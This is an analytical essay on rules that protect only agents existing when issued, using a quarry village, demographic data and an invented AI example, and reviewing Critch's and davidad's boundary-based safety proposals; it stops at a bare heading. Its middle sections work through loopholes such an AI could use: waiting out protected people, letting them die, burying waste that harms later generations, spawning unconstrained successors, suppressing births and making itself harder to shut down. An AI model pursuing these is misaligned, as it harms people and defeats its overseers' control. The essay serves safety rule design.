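# Constraints that protect only the agents existing when they are issued: attrition of the protected and exposure of their successors

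## Protecting only the agents that exist when a rule is made

A snapshot constraint is a rule that protects the agents that exist when it is issued and no others. An agent here is anything that acts and can be harmed, such as a person, a firm, a nation or perhaps an AI system. Such rules appear in housing law, land settlements and wildlife protection, and researchers have proposed similar ones for advanced AI. In each case, protected agents die, break up, merge or are replaced, and no new agents gain protection, so the rule covers fewer and fewer of the agents that exist.

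Suppose a council licenses a quarry beside a village of 100 people on the condition that the company never harm any of the 100 villagers, whom the licence lists by name. At first this protects everyone in the village. If 2 percent of the villagers die each year and as many newcomers replace them, about 36 of the 100 people living there after fifty years will be on the list. The other 64 will live beside the same quarry, but the company will owe them nothing under the licence.

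For AI, rules of this kind are still proposals that researchers debate. In other areas, protected groups have already shrunk. This has happened to tenants with protected rents, to the Alaska Natives enrolled under a 1971 settlement, and to a Florida sparrow.

### Two rules that look alike

Write P₀ for the set of agents that exist when the rule begins, and Pₜ for the set that exists at a later time t. The party under the rule is an optimizer, meaning a person, firm or AI that picks whichever permitted actions best serve its goal. The council could have bound the quarry company in either of two ways:

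- Snapshot constraint: for each agent i in P₀, at every time t, the optimizer does not harm i.
- Tracking constraint: at every time t, for each agent i in Pₜ, the optimizer does not harm i.

The fixed set P₀ is called the protected cohort, and the loss of its members is called attrition. A successor is an agent that comes to exist after the rule begins, whether by birth, creation, merger or replacement. The tracking constraint protects successors from the moment they exist, while the snapshot constraint never protects them.

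Snapshot and tracking rules differ in little more than the order of two phrases, and logicians have studied that reordering for decades. Read as a claim about time, the Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, permits a step from "each thing that now exists will always be so" to "it will always be the case that each thing then existing is so", which is the step from snapshot to tracking. Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, rejected the formula in 1957. According to *In Defence of the Barcan Formula* (Cresswell, 1991), he did so because what always holds of everything existing now need not hold of whatever exists later. Cresswell defends the formula by letting "everything" range over all past, present and future individuals. A rule with that range would cover successors from the start, although no council could list them all by name.

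The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* states that, if "everything" means everything present at the time, the snapshot rule implies the tracking rule exactly when nothing new ever appears, and the tracking rule implies the snapshot rule exactly when nothing ever disappears. A village with births and deaths meets neither condition, so the company could keep either rule while breaking the other.

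Less obviously, the company could also break the snapshot constraint while keeping the tracking constraint. Suppose a listed villager dies in 2040, and in 2060 the company digs up her grave. She is not a member of P₂₀₆₀, so the tracking constraint doesn't protect her. The snapshot constraint covers "every time t", including 2060, so the company breaks it if the dead can be harmed, which is an old dispute. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think there is at least a colorable claim that the dead can benefit, for example when others carry out their wishes. A drafter can avoid the question by adding "while i exists" to the snapshot constraint. That makes it strictly weaker than the tracking constraint, since an optimizer that keeps the tracking constraint then keeps the snapshot as well.

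Ordinary wording often leaves the difference unclear. "The residents" can be shorthand for a list of names or a description that different people fit at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the Pope has been sovereign of Vatican City since 1929, but Jorge Mario Bergoglio has not. A snapshot constraint works like the name and a tracking constraint like the title. If a licence says only "the residents", a court has to guess which the council meant.

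### Measuring what is left

Coverage is the share of the agents existing at a given time that the rule still protects. For a snapshot constraint it is the number of P₀ members who still exist, divided by the size of Pₜ:

coverage(t) = |P₀ ∩ Pₜ| / |Pₜ|

In the village, 98 percent of the remaining cohort survives each year and the total stays at 100, so coverage after t years is 0.98 to the power t. After 35 years, coverage is about 49 percent. The cohort half-life, the time until half of the protected cohort is gone, is a little over 34 years.

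Coverage and half-life measure different things, so either can mislead on its own. If the village also grows by 1 percent a year, the same 49 survivors live among roughly 142 people after 35 years, and coverage is 35 percent. If 100 newcomers arrive and nobody leaves, coverage halves. If nobody new arrives, coverage stays at 100 percent even as the cohort dies out.

Turnover varies widely with the kind of agent. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) develops formal methods for systems whose set of agents may change at every step, such as an open network that users join and leave. A list of the users connected at noon could be mostly out of date by evening.

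### Four ways off the list

Agents leave the cohort by death, dissolution, replacement or merger. Dissolution is the equivalent of death for agents without a single body, as when a firm winds up or a state falls. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) distinguishes it from lesser injuries. Someone who enters a closed country illegally violates its border, whereas an invader who overthrows the government destroys the country's capacity to have a border of its own. In replacement, the holder of a role is lost and another agent takes it over, as when a village gets a new baker. The loss is easy to miss because the number of agents stays the same.

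Merger is the unclear case, because the wording of a snapshot constraint does not settle whether the merged agent is protected. Suppose the council had listed businesses as well as people, and the listed bakery merged with the listed mill. If the new firm inherits protection, then an unlisted business can also gain protection by merging with a listed one, and the list is no longer closed. If it does not, the quarry company has a reason to encourage mergers. The choice also affects how coverage is calculated. If ten pairs among 100 listed agents merge, 90 agents remain, and coverage is 100 percent when the merged agents count as listed and 89 percent when they do not.

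A ban on harm will not usually prevent any of this, because agents often merge willingly. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, describes two paramecia that open up to each other to exchange DNA. Each lets the other's decision process keep operating, so neither commits a violation. Agents also sometimes survive a merger. Commenters on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) suggested that a friendship, a family or a company is a further agent alongside its members, with something of its own to protect. On that view, two listed villagers who marry stay on the list, and their household is a new agent that is not on it.

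### What a closed list buys and what it costs

The case for a snapshot is that nobody can gain by tampering with the membership afterwards. Under a tracking constraint, an opponent of the quarry can settle a newcomer above every seam of stone, and each newcomer adds another veto. The company can press the council to decide that lodgers or seasonal workers are not villagers. If the constraint instead protects a fixed list of 100 names, adding, removing or relabelling members does not change whom it protects.

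How much this matters depends on how easily someone can produce new members. Bostrom and Shulman consider the extreme case of minds that run on computers. They argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. A universal basic income would quickly run into the same problem. They also allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to weaken the incentive to make them. A snapshot constraint is a much blunter version of that measure, since it protects no latecomer, whoever made it and for whatever reason.

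This bluntness is hard to defend ethically. Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. But leaving a being of equal status with no protection from harm is harder to justify than withholding a vote from it. A closed list also has a practical problem, because it is most useful against manipulation where agents are easy to copy, which is also where newcomers outnumber the protected cohort fastest.

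A rule that protects only the agents existing when it is made fails in three separate ways. One is that it exposes their successors, and how badly depends on whether the optimizer can choose whom it harms. Quarry dust drifts over the whole village, so a single listed survivor with weak lungs keeps all the neighbors protected until that survivor dies, when everyone loses protection at once. If the harm is a poisoned well on one family's land, the company can target an unlisted family from the first year.

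Another failure is pressure on the cohort to leave. Protecting each listed villager denies the company some profit until that villager is gone. The company may respond by waiting out, which means postponing a forbidden gain until those whose protection forbids it are gone. Whether this is profitable depends on how fast the cohort shrinks and what the delay costs. The company may also speed up departures by means that fall short of harm, such as buying people out or declining to help them. The line between these means and harm is not always sharp. One commenter on *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* asked when repeated small violations amount to dissolution, as when thieves steal from a house so constantly that its owner can never build up any property. A tracking constraint removes much of the pressure, because a departing villager's replacement is protected too. Some pressure remains,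 because a company that could keep all newcomers away would end up beside an empty village, free to do as it liked.

A rule made for particular people can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to bind the living after those people are gone. If the licence forbids blasting on certain days because the original villagers kept them holy, the ban may outlast everyone who cared about it. The successors then bear the burden of a promise to the dead, while the same licence leaves them exposed to the dust. Adding "while i exists" to each clause would fix this, but it would also give the company more to gain from each death.

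### Constraints and goals

All of this concerns a constraint against harming the listed agents, which is different from a goal of looking after them. If a listed villager falls ill and the company's doctor has a cure, the goal would require the doctor to offer it, but the constraint would let the company withhold it. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, took this view of an AI that withholds a cure in a reply to *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*: "Omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact." He therefore wants a handful of constructive goals, such as clean water and food, alongside the prohibitions. According to a passage in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, an AI could satisfy such safety criteria without valuing humans as ends in themselves.

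An optimizer under a constraint that protects only a fixed cohort has more freedom after each member's departure, so at best it is indifferent to keeping the cohort alive. An optimizer whose goal is the cohort's total welfare loses something with each departure and will try to prevent it. (If the goal is average welfare, the death of the least happy member raises the score, which is one reason to word such goals with care.) Successors are unprotected in both cases, but they may fare worse under the goal, because they use food and space that the optimizer would rather give to the cohort.

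Both instructions need some account of what counts as harming an agent, and several AI safety writers try to define harm in terms of the agent's boundary, which some of them call a membrane. A boundary divides an agent's inside from its surroundings. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. In his definition, the boundary has a passive part, through which the world acts on the agent, as in perception, and an active part, through which the agent acts on the world. Influence that reaches the inside by any other route is a breach. Speaking to someone is ordinarily not a breach, because speech arrives through the senses, but stabbing them is, because the knife bypasses the senses. Critch and davidad have both built proposals on this idea, which is attractive because an AI might be able to detect breaches without first working out what each person wants.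 The idea does not settle whose boundaries count. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asked when a fetus or a baby gets its own boundary. Under a tracking constraint, somebody has to answer that question for every new arrival, while under a snapshot constraint they have to answer it only once, for those already on the way when the rule takes effect.

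## A worked example: an AI barred from harming anyone alive at its launch

A quarry company may not last long enough to benefit as the list of protected people empties, but an AI might, and it could plan around the list from its first day. The following example is invented and uses deliberately simple numbers.

Engineers launch an AI on 1 July 2025. Its goal is to build as much computing hardware as it can, and its one rule is never to harm anyone who is alive on the launch date. This rule is a snapshot constraint, and its protected cohort is everyone on Earth that day, about 8.23 billion people. Many of the best building sites are inhabited, and the AI can use them only by harming whoever is there. The AI always obeys the rule, but the rule doesn't protect anyone born after the launch date, such as a baby born on 2 July.

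### A constant risk of death

Suppose that every listed person, young or old, has the same 1-in-40 yearly risk of dying. The average remaining life is then 40 years, a round number that Bostrom also uses in a paper on when to launch superintelligence. If the risk acts continuously, the expected share of the cohort still alive after t years is

S(t) = exp(−t/40)

The share reaches one half when t = 40 × ln 2, so the cohort half-life is 27.7 years. After 40 years, 37 percent of the cohort remains.

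How much this helps the AI depends on whether it can take its gain in pieces, as it can with building sites. When a listed widow dies and a grandson born after the launch moves into her house, the AI can build there, as long as the work does not hurt listed neighbors. After 27.7 years about half of such sites are open to it.

Now suppose that the AI wants to surround the sun with solar collectors, which would leave the Earth dark and frozen. That would harm everybody, so a single listed survivor anywhere blocks the whole project. The gain is indivisible, and the AI has to wait for the last death in the cohort. While k listed people remain, the next death comes on average 40/k years later, so the average wait for a cohort of N people is

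40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) years

For large N, the sum in brackets is close to ln N + 0.577. The wait is 207 years for a village of 100 people and about 936 years for all 8.23 billion.

### Real mortality

People do not die at a constant rate. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts deaths in 2026 at 63.6 million. That is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, whereas the constant-risk model implies about 2.5 percent. There are 132.5 million births in the same year, and a rule issued in 2025 protects none of those babies.

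UN age projections let us estimate how many listed people will still be alive in 2050. The survivors on 1 July 2050 of everyone alive on 1 July 2025 will be exactly those aged 25 or over. Visic, in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, gives the UN's central projection for 2050 as 9.66 billion people, and Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives the number under 25 as 3.25 billion. That leaves 6.41 billion survivors, or 78 percent of the launch cohort.

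The survivors in 2075 will be the people aged 50 or over, and their number has to be interpolated. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019) projected a median age of 39.2 for that year, so half of the world's people would be older than that. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, expects 20.7 percent to be 65 or over in 2074. A straight line between those two points puts about 38 percent at 50 or over. In a world population of a little over 10.2 billion, that is roughly 3.9 billion survivors, or 47 percent of the cohort.

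The survivors in 2100 will be at least 75. A forecast in *The Lancet*, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, projects 2.37 billion people older than 65 in that year (uncertainty range 1.91 to 2.87 billion). Hood (2020), reporting on the forecast for the news agency AFP, puts the number over 80 at 866 million. Interpolating between the two gives about 1.4 billion people aged 75 or over, a sixth of the launch cohort.

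A different calculation gives nearly the same answer. Brookings' *Living into the 22nd century* (2020) estimates that more than 900 million people alive in January 2020 can expect to reach the next century, including almost two-thirds of that month's newborns. Adding two-thirds of the babies born between then and July 2025, at about 130 million a year, brings the total close to 1.4 billion.

| Year | Launch cohort still alive | Constant-risk model | Coverage |
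|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 78% | 54% | 66% |
| 2075 | about 47% | 29% | about 38% |
| 2100 | about 17% | 15% | about 13% |

On these figures, the cohort's real half-life is about 47 years, longer than the model's 27.7. Coverage falls faster than the cohort shrinks because the population is growing.

Coverage is also less certain than the number of survivors. The Lancet forecast and the UN's projection differ by 1.4 billion on the total population in 2100, but only slightly on the number of people aged 65 or over, which the UN puts at 2.4 billion, according to Pew Research Center. Most of those people are already alive, and the projections differ mainly on births. Visic lists UN scenarios with lower and higher fertility that give 6.99 and 14.40 billion people in 2100. With the same 1.4 billion survivors, coverage would be about 20 percent in the first and under 10 percent in the second.

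The model and the estimate nearly agree for 2100, but only because the two curves cross around then. Under a constant risk of death, someone aged 95 is as likely to survive another year as someone aged 20. *Global Population Demographics* counts 52.6 million people aged 85 to 89 in 2026, 20.7 million aged 90 to 94 and 5.0 million aged 95 to 99. Each of the two older groups is less than two-fifths the size of the one before. Some of the drop reflects smaller generations at birth, but most of it is due to death. A constant annual risk of 1 in 40 would leave 88 percent of people alive after five years.

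The error is greatest for the last survivors. In the model, 5 percent of the cohort, or about 410 million people, are still alive in 2145, 120 years after the launch. All of them would be at least 120 years old. The longest documented human life is that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at age 122, so a realistic number for 2145 is close to zero. The AI that wants the solar collectors would therefore have to wait about 120 years instead of the 936 years in the model.

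The constant-risk model therefore makes the rule look too weak in the early decades and too strong at the end. Ordinary medical progress increases both errors. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995. As deaths bunch at high ages, the cohort stays large for longer and then disappears more quickly.

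### How much the wait costs

Whether a 120-year wait matters to the AI depends on its patience. A standard model of patience multiplies the value of a gain that arrives after T years by exp(−rT), where r is the yearly discount rate. An AI with an r of 5 percent discounts about as steeply as a business that wants a good return on its money. At 0.1 percent, the AI hardly minds delay.

| Wait | Value kept at r = 5% | Value kept at r = 0.1% |
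|---|---|---|
| 27.7 years | 25% | 97% |
| 120 years | 0.25% | 89% |
| 936 years | practically none | 39% |

The rule nearly abolishes the solar project for the impatient AI. For the patient one, it takes away about a ninth of the value, whereas the constant-risk model would have predicted a loss of more than half.

An impatient AI values a gain more if it can take it in pieces, because the first pieces arrive early. If every site has the same value and opens when its listed resident dies, the constant-risk model gives 1/(1 + 40r) of the undelayed value, which is 33 percent at r = 5 percent and 96 percent at r = 0.1 percent. Using the real survival figures, and spreading deaths evenly between the dates in the first table, gives about 19 and 95 percent.

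Even 0.25 percent of a large gain is better than nothing, so impatience alone would not make the AI give up on the solar project. It would also need a better alternative. Suppose the engineers offer to give it hardware immediately, worth a tenth as much as the project's gain, if it abandons the project for good. An AI facing a 120-year wait accepts if its r is above 1.9 percent, while one facing a 27.7-year wait accepts only if its r is above 8.3 percent.

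The discount rate can reflect risk rather than impatience. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay about the moral weight of future people, describes a discount for the chance that those people never exist, separate from any preference for the present. Similarly, if an AI faces a 5 percent chance each year that someone will shut it down or replace it with a system with other goals, it values a gain in 2145 as little as an AI with an r of 5 percent and no such risk would.

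Engineers could therefore make waiting unattractive by replacing their AI often. Capping how far ahead it plans, as some boundary proposals do, would have a similar effect. But the AI can lower its own r by becoming harder to shut down. A rule against harming listed people does not forbid that if nobody on the list gets hurt.

### What else the rule permits

Alignment writers have described parts of this pattern before. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When people forbid an optimizer one route to its goal, it tends to find the closest route that is still open. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Bostrom's AI waits until it is stronger, while the AI in this example could be strong from the first day and waits for the people it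 is barred from harming to die.

It also has quicker options than waiting for natural deaths.

#### Letting people die

If the rule bars only harmful acts, the AI can let listed people die of causes it could have prevented, like the quarry company that withholds a cure. Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) centers on the same gap. A research base uses robots whose first law lacks its second half, so they may not injure a human being but may let one come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

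The hardware-building AI could do something similar on a larger scale. It could supply a cheap medicine until every other manufacturer had closed, and later stop. Whether stopping counts as an act is open to dispute, and the AI would have a strong reason to argue that it doesn't. It could also sell people fast motorcycles, so that any deaths would result from their own riding. In the constant-risk model, raising the yearly risk of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30 shortens the protected group's half-life from 27.7 years to 20.8. Landlords with protected tenants have also looked for ways to make them leave sooner.

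A tracking constraint also forbids only harm, so it does not close this gap. It does reduce the reward, because it protects the widow's grandson too. Closing the gap would require a duty to rescue, and an AI with such a duty toward 8 billion people might have little time for anything else.

#### Acting now and harming later

The AI can also take the harmful action immediately, if the harm occurs after the cohort has died. Suppose making the hardware produces poisonous waste, and the AI buries it in drums that will start leaking into the groundwater after 130 years, when nobody on the list will be alive to drink it.

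The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a smaller case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Parfit argues that it makes no moral difference that the child did not exist when the glass was left there. A snapshot constraint in force when the glass was left would not protect the child, because it covers only people who were alive when it was issued.

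This may be the most worrying of the permitted moves because it requires no patience. The AI has its hardware today, and the victims are injured later. An r of 5 percent made the solar project nearly worthless, but it makes no difference to the value of the drums. The main restraint is the risk of an early leak, since drums that failed after 50 years would poison the water while almost half of the cohort was still drinking it.

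A tracking constraint protects Parfit's child only if the AI checks who exists when the injury happens. The AI must then consider later injuries before it buries anything. If it checks only who exists when it acts, burying the drums harms nobody in the current population. The words "at every time t" fit either reading, so a drafter would have to specify the time of injury.

Another of Parfit's arguments, the non-identity problem, raises a difficulty even for a tracking constraint. The child in the wood would have existed whether or not anyone left the glass there. But over a century, a large industrial program changes where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. The people who drink the poisoned water in 2155 might never have existed if the AI had built less. If harming someone means making that person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the victims'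 lives are still worth living, the AI could argue that it has harmed none of them. A tracking constraint blocks this argument only if its definition of harm includes poisoning a person regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

#### Creating successors and moving resources to them

The AI can create new agents, such as companies or digital minds, to hold what it wants instead of waiting for heirs to be born. Listed homeowners might refuse to sell to the AI but agree to sell to a friendly new housing company. They get a fair price, so the AI has not harmed them, and it can then do as it likes to the company. Eventually everyone on the list is alive and unharmed but owns nothing that stands in the AI's way. How long this takes depends on the housing market and hardly at all on how soon the listed people die.

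A tracking constraint does work here, because it protects the housing company from the day the company is created. The AI could still buy the houses openly, but then the owners would know who they were dealing with.

Neither rule stops the AI's creations from doing harm, because both restrict only the AI itself. If the AI builds a second AI with the same goal but without the rule, the list protects nobody from the second one. To prevent this, the drafters would have to count harm by the AI's creations as harm by the AI, or require the AI to pass the rule on to them.

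#### Encouraging mergers

Unlike people, companies and states can merge, and digital minds perhaps could too. Suppose the list of protected agents includes a billion digital minds, and the AI offers extra memory to any two that combine. Many may accept gladly. If merged minds lose their protection, one round in which every mind paired up would leave none of them protected. If merged minds inherit it, about 30 such rounds would still reduce the billion to one.

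Under a tracking constraint, no merger leaves anyone unprotected, but the AI may still have a use for mergers. If each protected mind can veto a project, 30 rounds of merging minds in pairs leave the AI with only one mind to persuade.

### What tracking makes the AI want

A tracking constraint thus closes some of these gaps and narrows others, but it also gives the AI the same incentive the quarry company had to keep newcomers away. If the AI must protect everyone on Earth, the newcomers are babies, and preventing a conception does not harm anyone who exists.

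The AI could lower birth rates without doing anything that looked sinister, for example by offering free contraception, absorbing entertainment and artificial companions that are more agreeable than most human partners. The UN's low-fertility scenario assumes half a child fewer per woman than its central projection, which reduces the projected world population in 2100 by 3.2 billion. Global fertility has already fallen from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the UN, and more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable in the long run.

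Each missing person helps an AI that seeks a divisible gain, but an AI that seeks an indivisible one needs the population to reach zero. If fertility worldwide settled at 1.4 births per woman, the level below which the UN calls it ultra-low, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of 10 billion would then take some 57 generations to fall to a single person, or about 1,700 years at 30 years per generation. After that wait, an AI with an r of 0.1 percent would keep 18 percent of the solar project's value, compared with 89 percent under the snapshot constraint.

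If births stopped, the wait would be back to 120 years. But people would easily notice the absence of babies and would have decades to respond, whereas a list that empties at the normal rate gives nobody cause for alarm. On balance, this favors tracking. A drafter could add a clause against interfering with births, but would then have to decide how much free contraception counts as interference.

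### Where the argument is weak

This example assumes an AI whose goal conflicts with the rule. An AI that cared about people in general would not want to darken the Earth in 2145, so the gap in its rule would do no damage. That is a good reason to work on the AI's goals, but a weak defense of the snapshot constraint. The rule is meant to provide some protection if the AI's goal turns out badly, and that is when the AI would use the gap.

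The argument also assumes that the AI values distant gains, and nobody can be sure that a given AI does. A system that cares only about finishing its current task will not wait 27.7 years for a building site. It might still bury the drums, since the benefit is immediate.

Another weakness is that the rule's reach depends on what counts as harm. Most babies born soon after the launch have listed parents. If the rule counts grief as harm, injuring these children also harms their parents, so the children are indirectly protected for as long as their parents live. This protection weakens over generations, since a child born in 2060 to parents born in 2030 has listed grandparents at best. It may also not exist even at the start, because on Critch's definition of a boundary, influence that reaches a person through the senses is not a breach, and parents learn of a child's death by seeing or hearing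 about it.

People could also change the rule. If the engineers reissued it every January with an up-to-date list, the unprotected would never exceed one year's births, about 1.6 percent of the population. The snapshot would then behave much like a tracking constraint, although it would still permit the buried drums. This is a strong reply as long as people keep control of the AI. However, each renewal would restrict the AI further, so the AI would have a reason to argue against it, and the ban on harm would allow it to do so.

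The last complication is that people may live much longer. The UN expects only a modest rise in life expectancy, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. But suppose medicine ended aging, leaving only accidents and other causes unrelated to age, with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. The constant-risk model, which is very inaccurate for people who age, would then be about right. The cohort half-life would be 693 years, and the wait for the last of 8.23 billion people to die would be about 23,400 years. Even at r = 0.1 percent, less than one ten-billionth of the solar project's value would remain. Building sites would keep half their value because some would open every year.

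An AI able to develop such medicine would also know this. A ban on harmful acts would allow it not to do the work, and under the snapshot constraint it would lose far more by curing aging than by curing any single disease.

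## Proposals to have AI respect the boundaries of people

In the last example, much depended on what the drafters meant by harm. Critch and davidad propose that the rule forbid breaches of a person's boundary instead, but neither makes clear whether such a rule would protect people born after it takes effect.

### Critch's definition

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. At each time step t, he divides the complete state of the world into four parts:

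- V, the viscera, is everything inside the living system.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the surroundings mainly control.
- E, the environment, is the rest of the world.

For a villager beside the quarry, V would include her thoughts and organs, A her speech and movements, and P whatever reaches her eyes and ears. A and P form a Markov blanket, so V and E influence each other only through them. Critch calls the blanket "directed" because influence enters through P and leaves through A, and "approximate" because some influence bypasses both in practice.

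He measures the inward leak, or infiltration, as

infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the amount that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Suppose you know everything about the villager at this moment, including what she sees and hears. Further facts about the quarry will help you predict her next thought or movement only if something is breaching her boundary, such as a stone from the blast that is about to hit the back of her head. A scanner that read her thoughts would cause an outward leak, called exfiltration, which is I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ), combined over time in the same way.

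Agg combines the leaks from all time steps into one number, and Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. In a safety rule, a maximum would avoid two problems with the averages. An average over eighty years could make one fatal second look negligible, and a discounted average would give a breach less weight the later it came.

Critch also requires that the viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep the system going. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it, as when paramecia open up to each other. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gives the human example of a patient who consents to surgery. Without a provision for consent, an overzealous AI guardian would stop the operation. For this reason, davidad thought Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would be better than his own version, but he could not yet see how to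 work out the mathematics.

Critch's formulas describe one system, divided into the same four parts at every step. A baby starts out inside its mother's viscera, so at some step someone has to assign it its own viscera, active boundary and passive boundary. Critch also describes humanity as a living system, which would include newcomers automatically, much as a body takes in new cells. But a body constantly loses cells without much damage, and a measure taken over all of humanity might barely change when one child dies.

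### davidad's bounded plans

davidad builds a larger scheme around boundaries. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes to keep superintelligent AI in a box, meaning a sealed computing environment, and to take only plans out of it. Each plan must solve a bounded task within a finite time, and software must verify that the plan meets certain safety criteria. One of them is that it does not violate "the natural boundaries of humans".

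In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe how experts and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, and stakeholders would write criteria for what a plan must achieve and avoid. An AI would then search for a plan inside the model, and software would try to prove a limit on the chance that the plan breaks a criterion. People would check the model and the criteria, which davidad expects to be far simpler than the plan.

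He would give a plan no extra credit for a chance of success above, say, 98 percent, because an AI rewarded for every small improvement in its odds would always have a use for more power. Each system also has a shutdown timer, and nothing that happens after the timer runs out affects the system's reward. Kolly and Segerie give the examples of a week for the system that directs the work and a minute for the narrow systems that carry out each task.

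These proposals rest on a hope that davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that a suitable set of prohibitions ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) can prevent catastrophe without a full account of what people value. The original version, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), applies to finite trajectories, or possible courses of events that come to an end. Kolly and Segerie repeat davidad's analogy that you can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, davidad called its account of boundaries his "current best hope" for the hypothesis. As quoted in *Safety First*, he expects that a rule to respect boundaries would not save people from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, but would help prevent deaths from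 violence or pandemics.

davidad put the chance of the whole scheme working in time at only about 30 percent. He hoped for criteria that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on them for decades could be risky. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* is more sceptical about this whole approach to ethics, and argues that a morality of duties is "no royal road to safe AI".

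### Which humans the rule covers

According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad's favorite goal in January 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Kolly and Segerie likewise write of "existing entities". This is a snapshot constraint if "existing" means existing at launch, or a tracking constraint if it means existing at the time of each action. By August 2023, davidad wrote simply of "humans" in *A list of core AI safety problems*. In February 2024 he agreed that he chiefly meant the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for their own sake), "namely humans", and to some degree those of animals and plants. Neither of these later texts gives a date by which a human must exist to be protected.

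The tracking reading is more natural, because davidad wants to prevent catastrophes, and killing every baby born after a plan's first day would obviously be one. But a formal proof cannot rely on the natural reading. Whoever writes the criteria must specify either a fixed set of people or a set that the model updates as people are born, and the fixed set is probably easier to write. davidad intends people to help build the model's inventory of entities, so they would have to make this choice. Kolly and Segerie leave open the related question of whether the stakeholders who negotiate the criteria should include people from the future.

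### What a finite horizon buys

Suppose the drafters choose the fixed set and make a new list of everyone alive when a plan begins. The numbers below use the UN's rates for 2026.

| Length of plan | Deaths worldwide | Births worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | about 120 | about 250 |
| One week | 1.2 million | 2.5 million |
| One year | 63.6 million | 132.5 million |

At these rates, coverage is above 98 percent at the end of a one-year plan and above 99.9 percent after a one-week plan.

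The timer has a larger effect on the AI's incentives because it removes nearly all the benefit of waiting for the cohort to die. With a one-year timer, the solar project, which requires a 120-year wait, is worth nothing to the AI, however patient it is. The AI could still use building sites as they became free, but fewer than 1 percent would become free within the year.

It does much less for the babies themselves. Suppose the task is to supply a dry region with water for a year, starting in January, and the cheapest source is a well high in nitrate. Most adults can drink such water safely, but it can kill bottle-fed babies in their first months by stopping their blood from carrying enough oxygen. In January the list includes all the babies at risk, but by August it includes almost none, since nearly every baby young enough to be in danger was born after the plan began. A plan that used clean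 water until August and then switched to the well could pass the check.

The drafters could close most of this gap by also listing unborn children, because pregnancy lasts about nine months. The list would cover practically every baby born during a one-week plan, but for a one-year plan it would miss about 35 million babies conceived after the plan began. The drafters would also have to decide when an embryo counts, and the rule might stop an AI from assisting with an abortion. Protecting each child from birth avoids these problems, but doing so requires a tracking constraint.

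### Reissuing the rule for each plan

If the dangerous period lasted ten years and the drafters kept one list throughout, about one person in seven would be unlisted by the end. If they instead made a new list for each weekly plan, no baby would wait more than a week for protection.

The timer also answers an objection to the yearly renewals considered earlier, that the AI would have a reason to argue against them. An AI whose reward stops on Sunday loses no reward if the list grows on Monday. davidad made a similar point when a commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asked whether an AI might persuade people to ignore its timer. He replied that it would have no reason to unless training had given it a goal other than the intended one, which he expects formal verification to prevent.

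Renewing the constraint for each plan creates a different problem, because each plan may be judged against the world as earlier plans left it. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad says that an action pierces a boundary if it makes a model of that boundary predict worse than it otherwise would. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts, because the model predicts that people can walk out into nearby streets. But if the person is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete is no further breach. So one week's plan might narrow the only road out of a village and pass because people can still leave. After a few more such plans the road is barely usable, and a plan to close it might also pass because closing it changes little.

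The drafters could instead compare every plan with a world in which no powerful AI had acted. davidad would use such a comparison to penalize plans that change too much. After several years, though, that imaginary world would be hard to describe, and many of the children on the current list would never have been born in it.

Renewal also does not constrain AIs outside the scheme. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* pointed out that if the protection is temporary, an unfriendly AI can wait for it to end, unless the protecting AI also blocks any powerful AI that people have not approved.

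### Harm that arrives after the plan ends

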